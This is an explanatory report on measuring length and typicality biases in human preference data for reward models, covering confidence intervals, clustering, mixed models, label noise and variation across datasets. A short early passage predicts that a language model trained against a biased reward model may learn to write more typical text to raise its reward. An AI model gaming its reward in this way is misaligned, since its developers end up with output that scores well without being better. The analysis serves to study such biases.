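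Lamparth and colleagues also tested published corrections on five existing reward models. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts, when responses to different prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this association was stronger than the original association with length. A correction can therefore appear to remove length bias from a dataset as a whole while reversing it between responses to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter.

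They then prove that no score computed only on a fixed evaluation dataset can reliably detect substitution. They construct four cases with the same data, reward model and correction, but different starting language models. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but also shifts a second feature in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. All four cases produce the same scores on the evaluation data, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. To tell them apart, developers have to train the model and measure the other features in its new output. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to show that a correction had only removed a bias.

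The same could happen with length and typicality. If a reward model favours both, a penalty on length still leaves typical text rewarded, and the language model may learn to write more of it to raise its reward. This is a prediction, because the experiment's reported results cover confidence, accuracy and flattery but not typicality. A developer could test it by computing the per-token log-likelihood of the trained model's responses at each penalty level and comparing responses of similar length.

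### An analysis of the existing HelpSteer data

HelpSteer already contains what is needed to estimate α and λ together. The analysis would use the same correctness-matched pairs as Zhang and colleagues:

1. For each response, compute the per-token log-likelihood with the prompt in front, and count its tokens, sentences, list items, headings and bold passages.
2. Report the correlation between the typicality and length differences, along with the slope δ.
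3. Fit the regression on typicality alone, which should reproduce the published α of 0.57 with Llama.
4. Add the log ratio of the lengths and its square, then the difference in the number of sentences per token, and then the formatting counts. Use the same pairs each time.
5. Add word frequency in a separate regression, because it may be part of typicality.
6. Repeat the analysis on pairs of nearly equal length, and again with log-likelihood measured over only the first 50 tokens.

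The analyst should report changes in win probability as well as coefficients. Adding a useful predictor to a logistic regression can increase the other coefficients even when the features are unrelated, which could hide part of the fall in α. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), a study of AI judges, avoids this by calculating the average change in the predicted chance of winning when a feature switches direction and the length difference stays as observed. An analyst could do the same for HelpSteer by changing the typicality difference in each pair from one standard deviation below zero to one above.

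| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| α stays near 0.57 in every regression | Length and formatting don't explain the typicality coefficient |
| α falls towards zero when length enters | The published α mostly reflects length, or content that comes with length |
| α falls only when sentences per token enter | The published α partly reflects how averaging treats the starts of sentences |
| α falls only when word frequency enters | Annotators favour common words, or the clarity that comes with them |
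| The standard error of α becomes as large as the estimate | These pairs can't separate the two features |

An α that survives all of these regressions could still reflect clarity or relevance, which adding HelpSteer's coherence and complexity scores would partly test.

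## Confidence intervals and significance tests

Reanalysing HelpSteer would give several values of α, and some of the differences between them would be due to chance. A standard error estimates how much a coefficient such as α would vary if researchers repeated the study with a new sample. For preference data, its size depends on whether the new sample has new prompts, new annotators or both.

### Intervals for the HelpSteer estimates

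A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the regression and the standard error are right, intervals built this way contain the true coefficient in 95% of repeated studies. The z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error.

| Base model | α | Standard error | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.43 to 0.71 | 7.8 |
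| GLM 4.5 | 0.649 | 0.072 | 0.51 to 0.79 | 9.0 |

With Llama, a response that is one standard deviation more typical than its competitor has a 57% to 61% chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ for both estimates. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero.

Both regressions use the same pairs and helpfulness scores, so the two rows aren't independent tests. If these annotators happened to like typical text more than most people do, both estimates would be too high. Averaging two independent estimates with standard errors of 0.07 would reduce the standard error to 0.05. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two large base models, the average still has a standard error of about 0.07, so the second base model adds almost no information about annotators.

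### Pairs that share a response or an annotator

Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, but only three of the six pairwise differences are independent. For example, if the per-token log-likelihoods are −1.0, −1.3, −1.5 and −1.9, neighbouring responses differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the other three differences (0.5, 0.6 and 0.9) are sums of these.

The pairs' outcomes also depend on each other. HelpSteer scores each response's helpfulness separately, and the higher score wins the pair, so if the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. Four responses form six pairs, which could have 64 combinations of outcomes if they were independent, but only 24 are possible when the four scores differ. One mistakenly low score can also make a response lose all three of its pairs.

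Statisticians use the term "dyadic data" for observations that share members in this way. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) reanalyses a speed-dating experiment in which 278 women took part in 3,457 pairings and said whether they wanted each man's contact details. Standard errors that allowed for every shared participant were larger than those that treated the pairings as independent, and close to those that grouped the pairings by woman alone.

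Each response in a preference dataset belongs to one prompt, so grouping pairs by prompt keeps pairs that share a response together. Pairs in different groups can still share an annotator, who may judge hundreds of pairs across many prompts. An annotator who especially likes long answers will favour them throughout.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

The usual correction keeps the estimated coefficient and recalculates its standard error. For pair i, let x be the difference in the feature, y the outcome (1 if response A won, 0 if it lost) and p the regression's predicted chance that A wins. For a regression with one feature,

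S_g = sum of (y_i − p_i) × x_i over the pairs in cluster g

H = sum of p_i × (1 − p_i) × x_i² over all pairs

variance of the coefficient = (sum of S_g² over all clusters) / H²

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With several features, S_g is a vector and H is a matrix. The variance is then H⁻¹ (Σ S_g S_gᵀ) H⁻¹.

Clustered standard errors are calculated by adding up the errors within each cluster and then squaring the total. Three pairs that each contribute +1 add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the sum of squares as separate clusters, but 3² = 9 as one cluster. If they contribute +1, −1 and +1, a single cluster adds only 1. Clustering therefore increases the standard error when errors within a cluster tend to have the same sign.

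Zhang and colleagues call their standard errors cluster-robust but don't say what the clusters are. A rough calculation suggests the correction mattered. For 6,874 independent pairs, the standard error per standard deviation of typicality would be about 2/√6,874, or 0.024. The published figure in the same units is 0.073 × 0.62 = 0.045, nearly twice as large. Dependence between pairs could explain the difference, but so could a few extreme typicality differences that the straight-line model fits badly.

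Adding pairs also improved precision less than their number suggests. The full set has four times as many pairs and twice the spread in typicality. If the added pairs were independent and equally informative, the standard error of α would fall to about 0.017, but it fell only to 0.048. Correctness probably decides many of the added pairs, so they provide little information about typicality, and more of the pairs share responses, so they are less independent.

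If the clusters are prompts, the HelpSteer intervals still leave out dependence within annotators. An analyst who has identifiers for both can allow for both at once:

variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by annotator − variance clustered by prompt and annotator together

The last term groups only pairs that share both a prompt and an annotator, which the first two terms both count. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) applies two-way clustering to language models' survey answers, not human ratings. Each of its 116 questions has answers for up to 2,700 biographical profiles, so the researchers clustered by question and profile. The large effect of ideology remained significant, but several small race and age coefficients did not.

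### The design effect

The design effect approximates how much dependence increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The variance doubles, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and 1,000 such pairs are as informative as 500 independent ones.

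Large clusters can do more damage even when the correlation is tiny.

| Cluster | Pairs per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Standard error grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Annotator, small workload | 60 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Annotator, large workload | 1,000 | 0.02 | 21.0 | 4.6 |

The correlations are illustrative. For a regression coefficient, ρ is the correlation among the products (y − p) × x, so it depends on both the errors and the feature. When x is the length difference, annotators who differ in how much they like length create a positive correlation, because each annotator's products tend to have the same sign.

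Collecting more pairs per annotator eventually stops helping. With J annotators and a correlation of ρ between labels from the same annotator, the effective number of independent pairs can't exceed J/ρ. If ρ is 0.02, twenty annotators provide the equivalent of at most 1,000 independent pairs, even if they label a million.

### Resampling prompts or annotators

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To allow for dependence within prompts, the analyst resamples whole prompts:

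1. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep every pair belonging to each drawn prompt. If a prompt comes up twice, include its pairs twice.
3. Fit the regression and record α and λ.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each coefficient as its 95% interval.

To allow for dependence among each annotator's judgments, the analyst draws annotators instead and keeps all the pairs each one judged. The two versions can lead to different conclusions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, trained to work through problems before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. Each student judged every pair on five aspects, such as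 empathy and engagement, and gave an overall preference. These six measures, across three match-ups between models, gave 18 results.

Ten of the 18 confidence intervals excluded an even split when the researchers resampled story pairs, but only 5 did when they resampled annotators. GPT-5 led GPT-4o in overall preference in at least 99.9% of the samples that varied the pairs, but its lead wasn't significant once the analysis also allowed for variation between annotators. The result for these seven annotators therefore depended little on which story pairs were sampled, but a different seven might have preferred GPT-4o.

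Zilinskas and colleagues could not resample users because the Compar:IA release has no user identifiers. They instead resampled individual votes with replacement, which gave an interval of 5.7% to 10.6% for the 8.3% rise in odds per standard deviation of length. They also resampled whole weeks, which they note is no substitute for resampling users, and the intervals they report for bold text and vocabulary variety barely changed.

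The length interval would reach zero if the design effect were about 12. This would happen, for example, if each user cast about 56 votes and the correlation between a user's votes were 0.2. The result is probably safe if most users vote only a few times, but a small group of frequent voters could matter.

### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates how much annotators differ as well as their average preference. For length and typicality, a suitable model is

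logit P(A beats B) = (α + a_j) × typicality difference + (λ + b_j) × length difference + other terms

Here a_j and b_j are annotator j's departures from the average coefficients. The model treats each set of departures as normally distributed with mean zero and estimates its variance. Similar terms can let the coefficients vary between prompts.

Many mixed models give each annotator only an intercept, a constant added to the log-odds of choosing response A. If response A is the one on the left, the intercept measures the annotator's tendency to choose the left-hand response. Detecting that one annotator likes long answers and another dislikes them requires a separate slope for length for each annotator.

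In the story study, an intercept is enough because the outcome is whether the annotator chose the reasoning model. The equation is

logit P(reasoning model preferred) = β₀ + u_i + v_a

where u_i varies by story pair and v_a by annotator. GPT-5, in its automatic reasoning setting, won 60.0% of 140 overall judgements against GPT-4o. Treating the judgements as independent gives an interval of about 52% to 68%, but the mixed model gives 43.4% to 77.5%.

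The design effect accounts for most of that widening. The estimated variance of v_a, 0.49, implies a correlation of roughly 0.12 between two votes by the same annotator. With 20 votes per annotator, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.12 = 3.3, which makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide, compared with about twice as wide in the mixed model.

A slope can also describe how decisively someone chooses. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental-health questions annotated by clinicians, gives each expert an offset and a slope in a Bradley–Terry model. These account for differences in how strict experts are and how sharply they separate the answer options. The answer preferred by the question's author always ranked among the top three of five with this model, but sometimes came last with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

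### Few annotators

All these methods become less reliable when there are few clusters, because they estimate the variation between annotators from only a few people. In six of the 18 mixed models fitted to the story data, the estimated variance between story pairs was exactly zero. With 20 pairs per match-up, an estimate of zero could easily occur even if the pairs differed.

*What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic preferences with 65 participants, notes that cluster-robust standard errors can be biased even with that many clusters. It lists two corrections. The cluster jackknife repeats the analysis, leaving out a different participant each time, and the wild cluster bootstrap randomly reverses the sign of each participant's residuals. Analysts can also replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, such as 2.20 for 12 annotators or 2.45 for seven.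 This would widen the intervals from JudgmentBench's follow-up with 12 lawyers.

A sign test shows most clearly how the number of annotators limits significance. It counts how many annotators have a positive λ when λ is estimated separately for each. If every annotator were equally likely to lean either way, seven would all lean the same way with probability 2/128, or 0.016, and five would do so with probability 2/32, or 0.063. A study with five annotators therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold on this test, even if all five lean the same way and each labels 10,000 pairs.

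### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares the real estimate with estimates from shuffled data. To test typicality in HelpSteer, an analyst could:

1. Shuffle the log-likelihoods among responses that share a prompt and a correctness score.
2. Recalculate the typicality differences for all the matched pairs and estimate α again.
3. Repeat this 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffled estimates at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

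Shuffling responses preserves the overlap between pairs, which shuffling the 6,874 differences individually would destroy. The test doesn't need a formula for the standard error. However, shuffling breaks any link between typicality and length, so a small p-value could reflect a preference for length.

A conditional randomisation test avoids this by drawing new typicality values from their distribution conditional on each response's length and other features. *What Catches the Eye?* lists this test among its planned checks. The test suits experiments where researchers assigned the features at random and so know that distribution. For HelpSteer, an analyst would have to estimate the distribution, and an error in the estimate could produce a false positive.

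### Testing many features and detecting small effects

An analyst who tests 13 unrelated features at the 5% level has a 49% chance of at least one false positive if none of them affects preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues had 13 features in their main regression and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below a chosen level, here 5%.

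The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k / (number of tests). It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. For five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. The fourth p-value is above its threshold, although it would be significant in a single test at the 5% level.

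The story researchers didn't adjust their 18 confidence intervals for multiple comparisons. If no model had an advantage, about one of the 18 would exclude 50% by chance. Five did, so at least some of those advantages are probably real. Multiple testing is even less of a concern for HelpSteer's α, because a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ would remain significant after correction for millions of tests.

The opposite risk is missing a real effect. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. For a single feature in standard-deviation units, the number of independent pairs needed for 80% power is roughly

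number of pairs = 31 / coefficient²

Detecting a coefficient of 0.10 therefore requires about 3,100 pairs, or 6,200 if the design effect is 2. With only 300 independent pairs, the estimate would have to exceed 0.23 to be significant, which is more than twice the true value, so small studies that find a significant bias tend to overestimate it.

Using all 420 overall votes, the story study could detect a preference that differed from an even split by about 7 percentage points, or by 13 points for one match-up. These figures account for dependence between votes on the same story pair but not between votes by the same annotator, so the smallest effects the study could detect were larger than this. The study found no significant overall preferences, but that isn't evidence that readers were indifferent.

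### What a tiny p-value leaves open

More data reduces sampling error but not confounding. In the invented dataset, annotators reward length and ignore typicality, so the true α is zero, but a regression that leaves out length estimates it as 0.4. With a standard error of 0.07, the z-value is 5.7. If the dataset were 100 times as large, the standard error would be 0.007 and the z-value 57, but the estimate would still be wrong by 0.4. The significance test only checks whether the coefficient in the fitted regression is zero, not whether that regression should have included length.

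For HelpSteer, if an omitted property added 0.43 to the Llama estimate, correcting for it would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. The interval can't show whether such a property exists.

Changing which votes are included can also move an estimate outside its confidence interval. In the Compar:IA votes where the platform picked both models at random, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 5.0%. This is just below the 5.7% to 10.6% interval from all the votes, which include some where users chose the models themselves.

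A significant effect can also have little practical importance. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to a regression with formatting, the share of votes it predicted correctly rose from 63.5% to 63.7%. They also tested whether formatting features interact and got a p-value below 0.001, but adding the interactions didn't improve the predictions. With 137,113 votes, even very small departures from a model without interactions are significant.

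### Random errors in the labels

Annotators don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about the participant, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of cases when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

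Suppose that each person has a definite preference, but a recorded choice has probability e of being flipped at random. Two choices agree if neither or both are flipped:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

The solution below one half is e = 0.20. A response that would win with probability p if there were no flips then wins with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

When preferences are split almost evenly, random label flips reduce any advantage to 60% of its true size, so a small coefficient shrinks by about the same proportion. Large coefficients shrink more.

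| Chance of winning without flips | Chance with flips | Log-odds without flips | Log-odds with flips | Share of log-odds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |

Detecting a small effect then takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many pairs.

The 60% estimate for the remaining share of a small coefficient is rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the confidence interval for 68% agreement would be about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a remaining share of 39% to 76%. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

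Inconsistent choices aren't necessarily errors, since the Bradley–Terry model already assumes that choices vary. Someone with a steady 60% chance of choosing A would make the same choice twice only 52% of the time, even without making mistakes. Correcting for flips therefore makes sense when estimating what annotators would choose if they never slipped, but not when predicting the choices they will actually make.

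Random flips can't create a typicality or length bias, though they would make the HelpSteer α too small. But errors aren't always random. Tired annotators who choose the longer response without reading either one would raise λ. Comparing their repeated choices wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would choose the longer response again.

### Telling noise from disagreement

If votes split evenly between responses A and B, every annotator may be undecided, or half may always prefer A and the other half B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous single votes can't distinguish these cases. They add a third case, in which nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice.

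| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Same person agrees on repeat | Share choosing a tie, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups have fixed, opposite preferences | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Repeated labels identify the second case, and a tie option separates the first from the third. To measure stable disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, then give each person an average vote. The variance of these averages between people, τ, satisfies

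disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's repeated votes = τ / 2

For example, if two people disagree on a pair 45% of the time and one person's repeated votes disagree 32% of the time, the gap is 13 percentage points and τ is 0.26. If both figures were 45%, τ would be zero, and random variation would explain all the disagreement. The proof assumes that each person's preference stays the same and that the two votes vary independently. Someone who remembers their first answer would look more consistent than they are. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data.

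The 68% repeat agreement measures how consistently participants agreed with themselves, but the study can't show how often they agreed with each other, because they judged answers to their own questions. In the story study, seven readers judged the same pairs and agreed little more than they would by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to real differences in taste, citing the readers' steady working times and confidence in their judgements, but nobody judged a pair twice, so the study didn't measure how consistent each reader was.

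Annotator identifiers show that one reader chose the reasoning model in 80% of the 60 pairs and another in 36.7%, a much wider range than seven people choosing at random would usually produce. This suggests a stable difference in how much readers liked the reasoning models' stories, but it doesn't show how much of their disagreement about any particular pair was stable.

A λ near zero for length could mean that annotators ignore length, or that some consistently favour long answers and others short ones. Random variation averages out as each annotator labels more pairs, but if annotators have stable preferences that differ, estimating the average preference takes more annotators. Researchers collecting a dataset could measure both kinds of variation by giving several annotators the same pairs, having each repeat some of them, and publishing anonymised annotator codes. With 300 independent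 repeats, a same-person disagreement rate of 32% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points.

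## Whether the estimates hold across datasets and annotators

A confidence interval for HelpSteer accounts for variation from new prompts or new annotators of the same kind, but not for the differences in another dataset, where the user requests, the models writing the responses and the annotators all change. A coefficient can describe human raters in general only if it stays similar across those changes.

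### Typicality in four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets other than HelpSteer. They computed the likelihood of every response under five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, then counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one. If typicality and preference were unrelated, the rate would be about 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Lowest of five rates | Highest of five rates |
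|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Skywork | Mixed | 58.8% | 61.7% |

Both the conference submission and the preprint report that the rates are 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but only 18 of the 20 are. The other two, 51.6% and 52.4%, are for TL;DR. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest rate is compatible with no association.

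Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 consist entirely of human judgements, and their rates average about 54% and 59%. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged, also averages 59%. Repeated exposure to familiar phrases can't have shaped GPT-4's judgements the way it shapes a person's, although GPT-4 may have learned human preferences in training. A rate of this size is therefore weak evidence for the psychological explanation.

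The check also doesn't control for quality, so annotators who cared only about quality would probably produce rates above 50% too. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model had the higher rate in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger typicality effect, but larger models also encode more facts, so their likelihoods may just follow correctness more closely.

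The HelpSteer regression cannot be repeated on most of these datasets because they have no separate correctness scores. HelpSteer2 has them, so the matched analysis was possible there. The description of the check also omits whether the likelihoods are sums or per-token averages. If they are sums, the rates could understate the association between preference and average likelihood, because sums tend to be higher for short responses and people tend to choose long ones.

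HelpSteer's odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation means that the more typical response wins about 57% of the matched pairs, if typicality differences follow a normal distribution. The HelpSteer2 rates are close to that. Raters picked the less typical answer in roughly four out of ten pairs, so neither figure supports the claim in The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* that they "almost always" picked the answer that the base models ranked as most likely.

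### Length and other traits in three human datasets

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared 40 traits across three collections of human judgements. They used 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, 10,000 from MultiPref, whose annotators include experts and non-experts, and about 8,000 from PRISM, which concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics. For each pair of responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded which one showed each trait more, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then measured how well those records agreed with the human choices.

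The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa values, which are 0 at chance and 1 when people always chose the response with more of the trait. Chance agreement here is 50%, so the share of pairs in which they chose that response is 50% plus half of kappa.

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Share of pairs where the trait applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 68% | 58% | 64% | 94–96% |
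| More structured formatting | 75% | 62% | 73% | 20–71% |
| More polite | 71% | 51% | 63% | 34–58% |
| More humour | 73% | 69% | 42% | 1–5% |
| Refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% | 5–16% |
| More offensive | 15% | 87% | 29% | 1–2% |

People chose the more verbose response more often than not in all three datasets, but the strength of the preference varied more than twofold. In log-odds, it was 0.73 in MultiPref, 0.55 in PRISM and 0.32 in Chatbot Arena. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because with thousands of pairs, the share of choices favoring the more verbose response is accurate to about one percentage point in each dataset, before any allowance for clustering.

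The traits that change direction mostly concern what a model should be willing to say. Offensiveness applies to about 100 pairs in the Arena sample, but the difference between 87% and 15% is far too large to be due to chance in samples of that size. We can't tell from the table whether Arena voters have different tastes from MultiPref's annotators or asked for different things.

An AI labeller's mistakes could distort these comparisons. One of the researchers labelled 100 Arena comparisons by hand, and Gemini agreed with those labels 90% of the time on verbosity but only 61% on factual correctness. The verbosity figures are therefore fairly reliable, though a word count would have been more so. The correctness figures are too unreliable to use as a control for quality.

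Within Chatbot Arena, the preference for verbosity also depends on the task. Findeis and colleagues report what amounts to a net lead, the share of all pairs in which people chose the more verbose response minus the share in which they chose the less verbose one. The lead was 16 points overall, 20 for songwriting and 16 for CVs and cover letters. For professional emails it was −3 points, and responses that the labeller called more concise had a lead of 10. The change of sign for emails is tentative, because the study doesn't give the number of pairs for each task and selected the traits with the largest differences for display. It makes sense, however, since a long email takes longer to read.

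### Features that change direction at equal length

Findeis and colleagues started from a list of traits, and they didn't adjust one trait for another. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features and controlled for length. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and subtract one from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from a few learned features. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
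2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature in words from example pairs. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't predict where the feature occurs.
3. Regress the preferred response on each feature, with the difference in word count as a control.

They applied this to seven datasets after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Two preferences appeared consistently, one for direct, relevant answers and one for structured formatting.

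Most other preferences were specific to a dataset. To compare them, the researchers had GPT-5 mini label the same dozen general features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and they present results for five. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature tested. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance, while annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, marked it down.

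Because the regressions hold word count constant, a simple difference in length can't explain the reversals. The study uses length only as a control, so it doesn't compare λ between datasets. It doesn't measure base-model likelihood either. But an informal tone or a joke changes how probable a text is, so α could plausibly vary too if readers reward these in one dataset and penalise them in another.

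Simple features also explain human preferences much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues compared how much predictions from their features and from a trained reward model improved on chance, using a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH. A few strong stylistic coefficients found in Arena votes therefore may not explain HH's choices equally well.

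### Experts, crowd workers and individual annotators

MultiPref allows the cleanest comparison of expert and non-expert annotators, because two of each judged every pair. Both groups saw the same prompts and responses, so any systematic difference comes from the annotators. Findeis and colleagues split each group's judgements into two sets to check how stable the results were. The table gives net leads in percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of the same pairs for comparison.

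| Trait | Experts, two sets | Non-experts, two sets | GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 30, 32 | 37, 37 | 38 |
| More structured formatting | 22, 23 | 25, 26 | 29 |
| More formal | 10, 11 | 12, 13 | 17 |
| More concise | −26, −27 | −31, −32 | −32 |

Experts favoured the longer response in about 66% of pairs and non-experts in about 69%. Hiring experts would therefore have reduced the measured preference for length, taken as the excess over 50%, by only about a sixth. The clinicians and lawyers in the studies described earlier also tended to choose longer answers.

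Experts' leads were also smaller on the other traits in the table, by roughly 10% to 16%, so the reduction isn't specific to length. Random label flips would have much the same effect, because they shrink every lead by the same proportion. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts might equally be judging content that the trait list misses, or disagreeing more among themselves. The leads alone don't distinguish these possibilities.

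Group averages can also hide large differences between annotators. Community Alignment records who made each judgement, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator and measure how much the coefficients varied. They varied most for the preference for prose over bulleted lists. The average coefficient was −0.37 per standard deviation, so most annotators preferred lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18% preferred prose. The preference also varied with age, gender and education.

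This matters most for datasets with few annotators. The true average of ten people drawn at random from that population would have a standard deviation of 0.42/√10, or 0.13, around the population's average of −0.37. One team could hire ten people who average −0.15 and another team could hire ten who average −0.60, and both would be measuring their own annotators accurately. For most other features, the standard deviation across individuals was 0.22 or less, so the average of ten annotators would have a standard deviation of at most 0.07.

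These models used the same length coefficient for every annotator, so they don't show how much λ varies between people. That variation could be estimated from existing data by giving each annotator a separate slope for word count in the same regression.

### Why coefficients differ when people don't

Two datasets can give different coefficients even if the same people judged both. The simplest reason is standardisation. Suppose that in every dataset, each extra 100 words raises the log-odds that annotators prefer a response by 0.20.

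| Invented dataset | Standard deviation of the length difference | Coefficient per 100 words | Coefficient per standard deviation | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers with a word limit | 20 words | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary chat | 100 words | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Long reports | 400 words | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.23 |

A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that length barely affects the ratings of people in the top row and very strongly affects the ratings of those in the bottom row.

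Raw units solve this problem only if an extra hundred words has the same effect at any length. If annotators respond to relative length instead, and the log-odds of preferring the longer answer rise by 0.5 times the log of the length ratio, then the increase is 0.35 for 200 words against 100 but only 0.09 for 600 against 500. A regression on raw word counts would then give a coefficient nearly four times as large for a dataset of short answers as for one of long answers. The flattening curve that Zhao and colleagues found in reward scores would have a similar effect.

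The mix of prompts can matter as much. In the Arena figures, the net lead for verbosity is −3 points for emails and +20 for songwriting. A dataset of four-fifths emails and one-fifth songwriting would therefore have a net lead of about 2 points, while one with the proportions reversed would have a lead of about 15.

What a dataset can measure depends on which models wrote its responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start a conversation about values, but PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and Community Alignment's mainly in content. If all the responses to a prompt have similar lengths, adding annotators will not produce a precise estimate of the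 length effect λ.

The qualities that accompany a feature also depend on which models wrote the responses. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators were probably rejecting advice the prompt hadn't asked for. One response to a request for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, recommended renting or thrift shopping to reduce waste. In the terms used earlier for length, the estimate is λ + b, and b depends on how the models write. It is large where the stronger models also write longer responses, and could be negative where weak models pad their answers.

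Estimates also depend on which pairs analysts keep. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues used only the best- and worst-rated of the four responses when predicting preferences. For Reddit, they required the winning comment to have at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the losing one. Such rules remove close calls, leaving less noisy choices, which tends to make coefficients larger than they would be across all pairs.

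### Pooling the estimates

A random-effects model combines estimates from several datasets without assuming that they share one true value. It treats the estimate from dataset i as

estimate_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the average coefficient across datasets of this kind, u_i is how far dataset i's true coefficient departs from it, and e_i is sampling error with standard error s_i. The departures have a standard deviation ω, which the analyst estimates from how much more the results vary than sampling error predicts. Each dataset then receives the weight

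w_i = 1 / (s_i² + ω²)

The pooled estimate is the weighted average, and its standard error is 1/√(sum of the weights). When ω is much larger than the standard errors, all datasets get nearly equal weight, however many pairs they contain. Movva and colleagues used the same kind of model to combine coefficients from individual annotators.

For example, the three log-odds for verbosity are 0.73, 0.32 and 0.55, each with a standard error of roughly 0.02 if pairs are independent. Their average is 0.54, and ω is 0.20, ten times the standard error. The intervals below that allow for ω use the t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

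| What the 95% interval describes | How often people choose the more verbose response |
|---|---|
| The average, if all datasets share one true value | 62.6% to 63.6% |
| The average, if true values differ | 51% to 74% |
| The true value in a new dataset | 38% to 82% |

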